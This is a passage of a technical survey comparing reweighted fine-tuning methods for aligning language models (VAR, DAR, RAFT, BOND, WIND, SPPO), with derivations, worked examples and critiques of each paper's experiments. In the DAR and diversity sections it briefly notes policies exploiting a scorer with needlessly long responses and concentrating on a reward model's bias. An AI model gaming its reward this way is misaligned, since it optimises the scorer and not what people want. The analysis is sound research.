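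Subtracting the average weight from every weight would fix this. The harmful response's weight would go from 0.17 to −0.83, and training would lower its probability directly. At the first gradient step, the gradients of the two versions point in the same direction on average, and the version with negative weights usually has less noise. The versions differ over later steps on the same data, where a fixed negative weight keeps lowering a response's probability however low it already is. Positive weights therefore make most sense in VAR's setting, where training passes repeatedly over old responses. A method that draws new samples every few steps can use negative weights more safely, because a response that has become rare soon stops appearing in the data.

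### How VAR compares with DPO and GRPO

Du and colleagues trained ten models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset designed to remove common biases such as a preference for long answers. They first tried Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but reward models often scored the rejected answer above the preferred one, which badly hurt VAR's performance. Unlike DPO, which uses only the preference labels, VAR depends on accurate reward scores.

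They then tested the models on 8,200 conversations from the Anthropic data. The table gives average reward scores for four of the models.

| Model | Before training | DPO | VAR | Supervised, then DPO | Supervised, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 30.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.7 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
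| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

VAR beat DPO on all ten models when training began from the pretrained model, and on nine of ten when supervised fine-tuning came first. The reward model that scored the test answers also supplied VAR's training weights, which favours VAR. However, it gave higher scores to longer answers, and after supervised fine-tuning DPO's answers were about twice as long as VAR's, which helped DPO. In one example about a car's fuel tank, the reward model gave 61 to a rambling DPO answer and 32 to a short, accurate VAR answer.

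A separate evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge gave mostly similar results. When training started from the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B, VAR won 71 per cent of its comparisons and DPO won 49 per cent of its own.

The DPO baseline may be weak. Du and colleagues trained VAR and DPO with the same settings, at learning rates of 5e-6 and 1e-5. The DAR experiments used 5e-7 for DPO, a tenth to a twentieth of those rates. The two projects used different optimisers and models, but a high learning rate could explain why DPO's validation reward fluctuated and fell early in Du and colleagues' runs while VAR's rose steadily. On a compressed version of the largest model, DPO scored 34.0, below the untrained model's 37.3.

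They also compared VAR with GRPO, which samples new responses throughout training. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and took 174 minutes per epoch, while VAR scored 67.3 and took 42. On Llama3.2-3B, GRPO scored 60.3 and took 188 minutes, while VAR scored 61.5 and took 37. The abstract's claim that VAR is over five times faster therefore holds only for Llama3.2-3B. GRPO's score on that model is also well below the 69.0 that DPO reached after supervised fine-tuning, so a better GRPO run was probably possible.

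VAR is slower than DPO. On four A100 GPUs, an epoch with Llama3.2-3B took 28 minutes and 31 GB of peak memory per GPU for supervised fine-tuning, 32 minutes and 39 GB for DPO, and 37 minutes and 38 GB for VAR. VAR loads the reference model to compute Ẑ, so it loses most of the memory advantage that weighted fine-tuning has over DPO.

The experiment on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts tested general abilities. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average over four benchmarks was 61.8 before training, 57.4 after DPO, 62.4 after A-LoL (an offline method that weights responses by their advantage) and 68.4 after VAR. The gain came mainly from one set of reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 29 to 61 per cent. On grade-school mathematics, VAR lowered accuracy from 86 to 74 per cent, about the same as DPO. In tests of conversation, DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a length-controlled win rate of 8.7 per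 cent against VAR's 8.3, and VAR scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 10.8 against 8.6. Du and colleagues do not report the value of β or any experiment that varies it, although β determines how unequal the weights are.

### DAR: one target from two penalties

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, introduced DAR as a way to learn from scores that a language model gives to fresh responses. The group later renamed it Dual-regularized Advantage Regression and extended the experiments in a conference paper by He, Qu and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. DAR maximises

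J(π) = E[ A(x,y) ] − β · ( α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) )

where π_t is the policy that generated the current batch, and the advantage A is a response's reward minus the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. The coefficient β sets the total strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the share that goes to the original reference policy.

Both divergences are averages over responses from π, so their logarithms combine:

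α · log( π/π_ref ) + (1 − α) · log( π/π_t ) = log( π / ( π_ref^α · π_t^(1−α) ) )

The two penalties therefore act as a single penalty for leaving a blend of the two policies. Putting this blend in the place of the reference policy in the closed-form solution gives the target:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1−α) · exp( A(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

The samples come from π_t, so each sample's weight is the target divided by π_t:

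w(x,y) = ( π_ref(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^α · exp( A(x,y)/β )

DAR drops Z(x) and relies on subtracting the average reward to keep prompts roughly balanced. The first factor discounts responses that are much more likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, and the second favours good responses. At α = 0.1, a response that has become 1,000 times more likely loses half its weight.

In the main experiments, each round used an online batch of 512, with four responses per prompt, and made four gradient updates. The new policy then generated the next batch. Gradient descent changes only π_θ, and DAR needs no value function.

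The penalty towards π_t limits how far the policy moves in each round. Samples from π_t provide little information about responses that π_t rarely gives, so a large step would depend on a few chance samples. The penalty towards π_ref limits the total movement over many rounds, which the plain repeated update does not limit.

With α above zero, the policy instead converges over the rounds to π_ref · exp( r/(αβ) ), rescaled to sum to 1. In the three-response example with β = 1 and α = 0.5, the probabilities approach 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. A small α still lets the policy move far from π_ref, because the effective temperature is α times β. At α = 0.1, it is a tenth of the β that applies within each round.

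In the 2026 paper, He and colleagues tested what happens without the reference term. As they lowered α, scores and response lengths both rose. At α = 0 the policy began to exploit the scorer with needlessly long responses, 8 per cent of which never ended properly. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar problem in DFT, another reweighted form of supervised training. DFT drifted steadily away from its reference distribution and trained unstably until a KL penalty was added to limit the drift.

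He and colleagues argue that PPO's separate restraints, the KL penalty towards π_ref and the clipping around π_t, force the policy to stay close to both models at once, which rules out more good policies as π_t moves away from π_ref. To test this, they added the double penalty to PPO while keeping its gradient-based training. On the helpfulness task, the modified PPO beat standard PPO in 59 per cent of comparisons without clipping and 60 per cent with it. Part of the gain may come from constraining the policy less tightly to π_ref, since most of the penalty can now be for distance from π_t.

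They also plot reward against KL divergence for DAR and find that it gets more reward for less divergence than its rivals. However, the divergence they plot for DAR is the blend of distances from π_ref and π_t. If α was 0.1, as in most of their experiments, nine tenths of the weight is on the distance from π_t, a policy only a few updates old. The plots therefore do not establish that DAR stays closer to the reference policy than its rivals at a given reward.

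### What a score adds to a preference

Online preference methods sample two responses from the current policy, ask a judge which is better, and train on the pair. The judge's binary label is the same whether the responses deserve 9 and 8 out of 10 or 9 and 2, and the judge must pick a winner even when they are equally good. DAR instead asks a language model to score each response from 1 to 10, which records the size of the difference and allows ties. Scoring four responses also gives a comparison for all six pairs among them, while a preference judge would need up to six separate comparisons.

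Scoring may also be easier, since the judge reads one response at a time and cannot be swayed by their order. He and colleagues compared AI judgments with human labels on about 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets. For summaries, Llama-3.1-405B agreed with the human choice on 79 per cent of pairs when it scored the responses separately and 73 per cent when it compared them directly. The figures were 74 and 68 per cent for helpful answers, and 82 and 60 per cent for harmless answers. Across the open models they tested, agreement on direct comparisons averaged 63 per cent when the response humans preferred came first in the prompt and 69 per cent when it came second. Scores can tie, and excluding tied pairs would make scoring look more accurate.

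DAR's settings discard much of this extra detail. The code rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, sets β to 0.05 and caps the weight at 20.

| Advantage, in standard deviations | exp(A/β) | Weight after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 485 million | 20 |

If we ignore the reference factor, a response slightly above its group's average gets the same weight as an outstanding one, and a response slightly below average gets almost no weight. If the advantages followed a normal distribution, 44 per cent of responses would have the maximum weight and another 44 per cent would have weights below 0.05. DAR at these settings is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the better half of its samples, but without the cap, one or two responses would dominate each batch.

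This probably explains why β made so little difference in the ablations. Values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 performed similarly in the 2025 experiments, and only 0.1 was clearly worse. A cap of 20 outperformed both tighter and looser caps. Even a single sample per prompt gave nearly the best results.

### How DAR compares with PPO and online preference methods

He et al. trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplied the scores or preferences for the online methods, and GPT-4-Turbo judged 1,000 test responses against those of the starting model. The table shows win rates for the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs. SLiC is a pairwise method similar to DPO, and RLOO is a policy gradient method that, like GRPO, compares sampled responses with one another instead of training a value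 function.

| Method | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Online SLiC | 78.3% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

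DAR's lead comes mostly from summaries. On harmless answers, the difference between DAR and GRPO is within the margin of error. Length may account for part of the gap on summaries, because DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters in the 2025 experiments, while RLOO's averaged 162. On helpful answers, DAR did well with shorter text, averaging 362 characters compared with 654 for online DPO.

A much simpler baseline in the 2025 paper repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on the best of four fresh responses. Its win rates on the three tasks were 98.1, 88.3 and 84.4 per cent, compared with 98.3, 92.7 and 85.8 for DAR. The baseline therefore achieves most of DAR's advantage on summaries without DAR's weights or double penalty. A drawback is that its summaries averaged 409 characters, which suggests that DAR's reference term is useful.

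He and colleagues tuned PPO only on the helpfulness data, searching over four learning rates and four penalties for unfinished responses. They acknowledge not getting good PPO results on all three tasks, and refer readers to other studies that did. The PPO baseline's mean win rate rose from 73.6 per cent in the 2025 paper to 78.8 in the 2026 one, so at least five points of the original gap came from how they ran PPO. For online DPO, SLiC and RLOO, the 2025 paper lists one group of settings per task and describes no comparable search.

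A second test used Qwen2.5-7B, with Qwen3-32B as the scorer and GPT-5.1 as the judge. DAR's mean win rate was 82.6 per cent, ahead of RLOO at 76.7, GRPO at 75.2 and PPO at 65.0. Its win rate on summaries fell to 80 per cent, so the near-perfect figure in the first test depended on the models used.

Differences were smaller with a conventional reward model. Starting from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, DAR raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked out of 10, from 8.33 to 8.54, while GRPO reached 8.43 and RLOO 8.41. DAR's length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 54.2 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for RLOO. In the 2025 version of this test, DAR scored 8.53 on MT-Bench and RLOO scored 8.50, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

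The 2026 paper also reports that DAR converged with half as many annotations as the online preference methods. The 2025 paper reports a larger reduction, of three to five times, but for all the methods that learned from scores, including PPO and RLOO. The numerical reward may therefore explain more of the reduction than the reweighting does.

In an ablation relevant to the dispute over negative weights, He and colleagues built DAO, which keeps DAR's double penalty but replaces weighted fine-tuning with a standard reinforcement learning update. DAO's reward collapsed during training, while DAR's stayed stable. This is some evidence for positive weights, because standard updates explicitly lower the probability of bad responses. But RLOO and GRPO also do this and trained successfully in the same project, so negative weights alone do not cause collapse.

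### What fresh sampling contributes

The clearest evidence on fresh samples in these experiments comes from DPO, whose mean win rate rose from 75.5 to 83.6 per cent when it was trained on new pairs instead of existing ones. However, AI labels also replaced human labels, and an AI judge may prefer a model that learned from another AI, so the new samples may not explain the whole gain. VAR, meanwhile, matched GRPO on two small models without generating new text. Neither paper's main experiments compare VAR with DAR, and their scores come from different models, data and judges.

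Fresh sampling seems most useful when the policy must move far from where it began, because the old data then contains few of the responses it needs to learn from. It also lets the scorer evaluate the policy's new mistakes, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. When a good dataset already covers the desired behaviour, one pass over it may be enough, and takes a quarter or a fifth of GRPO's training time.

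VAR is a reweighting method, but it is not iterative. Extra epochs reuse the same responses and weights, so they bring the network closer to the same target. Du and colleagues list an online version as future work.

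## Repeated best-of-N: RAFT, BOND and WIND

Repeated fine-tuning on the best of four fresh responses, the simple baseline that nearly matched DAR, belongs to a family of methods that select responses instead of weighting them exponentially. Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning on that response is equivalent to weighted fine-tuning that gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0. As β approaches zero, exponential weights normalized within each group approach these same values, unless responses tie for first place.

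Developers also use best-of-N when a model answers users, but every answer then requires N generations. The methods below do the extra generation during training, so the finished model needs only one generation per answer.

### RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning, which repeats three steps until the reward stops rising:

1. The current policy generates K responses to each prompt in a batch.
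2. A reward model scores them, and a script keeps the best response to each prompt.
3. The policy trains on the kept responses by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Like other forms of weighted fine-tuning, RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time. Its basic objective is to maximize reward, with no penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Developers can add one by subtracting PPO's KL penalty from each reward before ranking the responses.

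Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on LLaMA-7B, starting both from the same supervised model and using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each RAFT round used 2,048 prompts and made two passes over the kept responses. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a model predicts the human-preferred responses in the dataset, so lower is better.

| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average length |
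|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT's lead shrank to 44–32. RAFT took about seven hours to converge with K = 32, and the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

The comparison is mainly of historical interest because RAFT updated the whole network, while PPO updated only small added matrices (LoRA). Dong and colleagues used LoRA for PPO because full PPO training ran out of memory on eight 48 GB GPUs. They also tried only three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO.

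### The best-of-N distribution

The distribution that RAFT imitates has a simple formula. Suppose no two different responses to a prompt have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the policy scores no higher than y, and let F₋(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N draws do, which has probability F(y)^N. The probability that the best draw is exactly y is therefore

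π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N

The three-response example from the background section, ordered from worst to best, gives these values for N = 2:

| Response | Starting probability | F | F² | Best-of-2 | Best-of-2 again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The second round squares the cumulative probabilities again, which raises the original ones to the fourth power. Two rounds of best-of-2 are therefore the same as one round of best-of-4, and T rounds of best-of-N the same as one round of best-of-N^T. Ten rounds of best-of-2 use 20 draws per prompt and match best-of-1,024. Ten rounds of exponential reweighting with a fixed reward only divide β by ten.

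The identity assumes that the network copies each round's target exactly, but RAFT's results suggest that it doesn't. Best-of-32 sampling from the supervised model earned an average reward of 3.43, and one perfect round of training would have reached the same reward. The trained model reached only 2.29 after ten to twelve rounds. Differences in prompts or sampling settings may explain part of the gap.

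Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the formula as a reweighting. Any particular long text is very unlikely to appear twice among N draws, so for nearly all responses

π_N(y) ≈ N · π(y) · F(y)^(N−1)

This is the reweighting update with log F(y) as the score and β = 1/(N−1). The logarithm makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the score as much as moving from the median to the top.

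The formula also limits how fast a rare response can become common, because one round can multiply its probability by at most N. A response that starts with a probability of one in a million needs at least 20 rounds of best-of-2 to become nearly certain. The same limit applies to exponential weights when the training code normalises them within groups of N samples.

### Rank and reward size

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, while exponential weights depend on the differences between them. The table shows the results of applying both to the same starting probabilities with three sets of rewards.

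| Rewards of A, B and C | Best-of-2 | Exponential weights, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 20 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

Best-of-N needs no adjustment when a new reward model uses a different scale, and a single extremely high score cannot dominate the distribution. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make it harder for a policy to exploit a faulty reward model. The drawback appears in the second row, where best-of-2 halves the probability of A because of a score difference that may be pure noise.

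Rank also determines how well best-of-N does against the starting policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an intuitive argument. If we draw n + 1 responses from the starting policy and assign n to best-of-n and one to its opponent, best-of-n has the best response with probability n/(n+1). This is the highest win rate it can have, and repeated responses and ties can make the true rate lower.

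*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that, without repeats, best-of-n reaches this win rate at a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. Best-of-2 wins 67 per cent of comparisons at a divergence of 0.19, and best-of-32 wins 97 per cent at 2.50. No policy with the same divergence can have a win rate more than one percentage point higher.

The result is different if the goal is average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to their exponential weights. The KL divergence between this variant and the exact reweighting update falls in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary best-of-n at a fixed n cannot match that update in general. In one plotted example, it came close only at about n = 50.

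### BOND

BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains a network to generate from the best-of-N distribution. Like RAFT's supervised step, it minimises KL(π_N ‖ π_θ), but it also minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_N), to keep the network from spreading its probability too widely. Sessa and colleagues usually weight the two equally and call the weighted sum the Jeffreys divergence.

BOND minimizes the two terms of its loss differently. It minimizes KL(π_N ‖ π_θ) by training the network on the winning responses, as in RAFT. It minimizes KL(π_θ ‖ π_N) by sampling responses from the network and following a policy gradient, with log F as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(N−1). Although BOND's target is a reweighted distribution, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning for one of the two terms.

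BOND must estimate F by sampling. In a test on summarising news articles, Sessa and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt and counted how many scored no higher than the response being evaluated. Training with both divergences brought the network close to the target as measured by either one, while training with KL(π_N ‖ π_θ) alone produced lower-ranked responses.

A large N greatly amplifies errors in F, because the weight raises F to the power N − 1. If the true value is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.90, the weight at N = 64 is too small by a factor of 30. Iterative BOND avoids this by using a small N with a moving anchor, a copy of the policy from earlier in training. The policy learns to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling from the anchor, and after 1,000 training steps the current policy becomes the new anchor. In the summarisation test, runs with a fixed anchor levelled off while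 the iterative runs kept improving. Both achieved about the same rank for a given KL divergence, consistent with the N^T identity.

The practical version, J-BOND, samples three responses per prompt, one from the current policy and two from the anchor. The policy trains on the better anchor response by supervised fine-tuning. The policy's own response gets a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.

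This reward roughly approximates log F. A median response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which equals log 0.5. The approximation is poor for very bad responses. A response at the 1st percentile gets −2.72 on average, while the exact score is −4.61.

J-BOND also shifts the anchor's parameters 2 per cent of the way towards the policy's after every step. On Gemma 7B, this gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with a much smaller KL divergence from the reference policy.

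Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with RLOO, the policy gradient method that also served as a baseline for DAR. J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given divergence than RLOO did with any of four KL penalties, ranging from 0.001 to 1. The conference version of *BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), adds benchmark tests, in which J-BOND scored 54.2 per cent on grade-school mathematics, against RLOO's 45.4, and 31.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 26.6. J-BOND led by about one point on two other benchmarks.

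The evidence on answer quality is weaker. Gemini compared answers from the J-BOND and RLOO models with those of three Mistral models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. J-BOND's average scores were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than RLOO's, and the scores come from each method's best checkpoint. The experiments include neither PPO nor DPO. J-BOND was practical enough that Google used it to fine-tune the released Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 models.

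### What repeated best-of-N converges to

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that exact repeated best-of-N converges to the starting policy restricted to its top-scoring responses. In the three-response example, C ends with all the probability. If two responses with starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 tied for the top score, they would end with 0.67 and 0.33. A larger N only makes the policy reach this limit sooner.

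The limit of repeated best-of-N also solves a game in which two players each choose a policy and a judge compares one response from each. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. If the judge always prefers the response with the higher reward, a player using the limit policy never loses, because that policy always gives a top-scoring response. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it.

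Yang and colleagues show that repeated best-of-N also solves a variant of this game, in which each player maximises the average logarithm of a response's chance of doing at least as well as the opponent's. The logarithm comes from the log F score. It is hard to estimate from a few samples, because a response that loses every sampled comparison has an estimated score of minus infinity. Their method, WIND (win rate dominance), therefore uses the win rate itself and adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

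max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Both players face the same penalty. For any β above zero, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y beats π*) / β )

where ∝ means equal after rescaling to sum to 1. In the three-response example, C's equilibrium probability is 0.41 at β = 0.5 and 0.97 at β = 0.1, so the penalty prevents a complete collapse onto the best response.

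Blending the result of every round with the reference policy adds a similar penalty to repeated best-of-N, which then converges to an equilibrium of the logarithmic game with the same β. Yang and colleagues prove that this equilibrium and WIND's become nearly identical as β approaches zero, and confirm this in a simulation with 20 prompts and 100 possible responses.

The proof is of very little use for language models because its bound on the difference is proportional to the number of possible responses, which is about 10^470 for texts of 100 tokens. Even if the reference policy produced a top-scoring response 1 per cent of the time, β would have to be below about 0.000002 for the bound to rule anything out.

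### How WIND trains a model

WIND adapts an existing algorithm for solving games, magnetic mirror descent. With η as the step size and α = βη/(1+βη), each exact round computes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp( (α/β) · P(y beats π_t) )

This has the same form as DAR's target, with the chance of winning in place of the advantage. Yang and colleagues show that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1+βη per round, provided η ≤ β. The guarantee applies to the final policy, so there is no need to store and average the policies from every round. Convergence can still be slow, since at β = 0.1 even the fastest rate the theorem covers takes 70 rounds to halve the divergence.

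The practical version of WIND approximates this formula by regression. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a judge compares them. For one of the two, gradient descent moves the network's raw score (its log-probability before normalisation) towards

(1−α) · previous score + α · reference score + (α/β) · outcome

plus a constant for the prompt. The outcome is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

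A single outcome is a noisy estimate of the chance of winning, but the prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome, so with enough data the network still learns the right value. SPPO (self-play preference optimization), a related method that also scores responses by their chance of winning, compares each response with a group of K responses. WIND needs only two responses per prompt, which is the main reason it is fast.

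Yang and colleagues also bound the error of the practical version. Ignoring errors by the judge, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, grows roughly as 1/ε². The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network can represent every round's target exactly.
- Its parameters and scores stay within fixed limits.
- The equilibrium and every trained policy stay well covered by the reference policy, meaning that the average squared ratio of their probabilities to the reference policy's has a fixed limit.
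- The training loss has no poor local minima that could trap gradient descent (the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition).

The rate holds under these assumptions, but the constants are enormous, and one contains a factor of exp(2/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.1. The bound also includes a term equal to 2/β times the judge's largest error on any pair. At β = 0.1, a judge that reverses a single clear comparison adds 20 to the bound, which makes the bound useless. The theorem supports the design of the algorithm, but developers cannot use it to work out how much data to collect.

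### WIND's experiments

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round and a small pairwise preference model as the judge. They compared WIND with SPPO and with their own variant of J-BOND.

| Method | Mathematics (GSM8K), round 1 → 3 | Common sense (HellaSwag), round 1 → 3 | Conversation (MT-Bench), round 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 8.03 → 7.91 |
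| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 7.99 → 8.20 |

WIND improved on all three benchmarks between the first and third rounds. Yang and colleagues write that the other two methods got worse with more rounds, but SPPO's score on HellaSwag rose with each round. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all the scores were within 0.3 points of each other. The differences are small, the results have no error margins, and only MT-Bench measures the quality of open-ended answers. The table also omits the untrained model's scores, so it doesn't show how much any method gained overall.

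Yang and colleagues also timed the three methods in the same codebase on 16 A100 GPUs. They report that WIND took less time to run because it spent less time generating data.

### Loss of diversity

Repeated selection makes a policy's responses more alike. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study this for soft selection, in which a higher reward makes a response more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. They prove that each round raises the average of exp(reward) by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Over the rounds, the variance shrinks to zero, and so does the improvement. If the reward model is biased, the policy concentrates on whatever the bias favours, an effect that also appeared in their image experiments.

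Mixing reference data into every round prevents a full collapse. In the three-response example, if half of the training data comes from the reference policy and half from best-of-2 selection, the probabilities settle at 0.29, 0.26 and 0.45 instead of 0, 0 and 1. However, every response, including harmful ones, keeps at least half of its original probability. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy because it does not fully restore diversity.

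WIND's penalty works better for harmful responses because it can still make a very bad response much rarer. J-BOND's penalty provides less protection because it pulls the policy towards a moving anchor. In the Gemma experiments, J-BOND's divergence from the reference policy grew steadily throughout training, so developers have to decide when to stop training.

Some of the loss of variety comes from how responses are sampled and trained on, rather than from selection. When a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the average gradient is zero, so the model should not change. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested a common training loop that instead cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling and trains on each answer twice. Over four rounds, the entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, fell by 60 per cent. It stayed flat with exact sampling and a single pass. RAFT also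 trains on each response twice, so selection may not explain all of its sharpening.

Dong and colleagues found that the sampling temperature, which controls how random generation is, clearly affected the variety of the model's wording. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of distinct word pairs in its answers fell to 23.0 per cent, from 25.0 per cent for the supervised model. At 1.0, the share rose to 26.3 per cent, but reward was slightly lower. These figures measure variety across the whole test set, so a model could score well while always giving the same kind of answer to a particular prompt.

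*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) instead changes how the model generates its training data. For reasoning problems, it samples different approaches to a solution and leaves the training loss unchanged.

### Rejected samples

RAFT with K = 32 generates 65,536 responses per round and trains on 2,048 of them. The other 97 per cent are used only to identify the best ones. Larger groups also bring diminishing returns. In one set of runs, increasing K from 8 to 32 raised the final reward only from 2.18 to 2.33.

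Using smaller groups over more rounds reduces the waste. If the network copied each target perfectly, five rounds of best-of-2 would match best-of-32 with 10 draws per prompt instead of 32. J-BOND relies on this, and its policy gradient also uses losing responses. WIND goes further by giving both losing and winning responses a regression target. BoNBoN keeps larger groups but combines supervised fine-tuning on the best response with a DPO-style loss on both the best and worst responses.

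Samples that take a lot of compute to generate can also be used to train several models. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B on the selected responses from LLaMA-7B's RAFT run. It reached a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it was trained on its own best responses.

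## SPPO and iterated DPO: reweighting by the probability of winning

RAFT and BOND rank responses by a single score, which works only if preferences are consistent. Suppose a judge compares three responses to a prompt and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these preferences, because it would have to give A a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison.

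Cycles can appear even when every individual is consistent. If three equal groups of people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Consistent people cannot produce majorities as high as 0.8 for all three preferences, because any ranking agrees with at most two of them, so some judges in the example must have cyclic preferences. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from 1954 that the preferences of populations can form cycles.

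### The preference game

Without a reward, a response can still have a win probability against the current policy, which is its average chance of beating a response drawn from that policy:

P(y beats π) = Σ_y′ π(y′|x) · P(y beats y′)

If the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A's win probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53. The win probabilities for B and C are 0.41 and 0.56. C has the highest because it usually beats A, the policy's most common response.

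*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed aligning models by finding the Nash equilibrium of a preference game like the one WIND uses. No other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses each response with probability one third. A policy that always answered A would lose to C 80 per cent of the time.

If one response beats every other response more than half the time, the equilibrium gives it all the probability, even if it wins only narrowly. The game therefore changes the goal only for prompts where no such response exists.

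### How SPPO trains a model

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced SPPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. It uses the win probability as the score in the reweighting update:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( η · P(y beats π_t) ) / Z_t(x)

The step size η has the role of 1/β, so a larger η means a larger change per round. With η = 1, one round changes the example as follows:

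| Response | Starting probability | Win probability | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.70 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.41 | 1.51 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 0.21 |

SPPO approximates this update by regression, as WIND does. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares them with one another. A response's average result against the group is the estimate of its win probability. Gradient descent then trains the network on the best and worst responses with the loss

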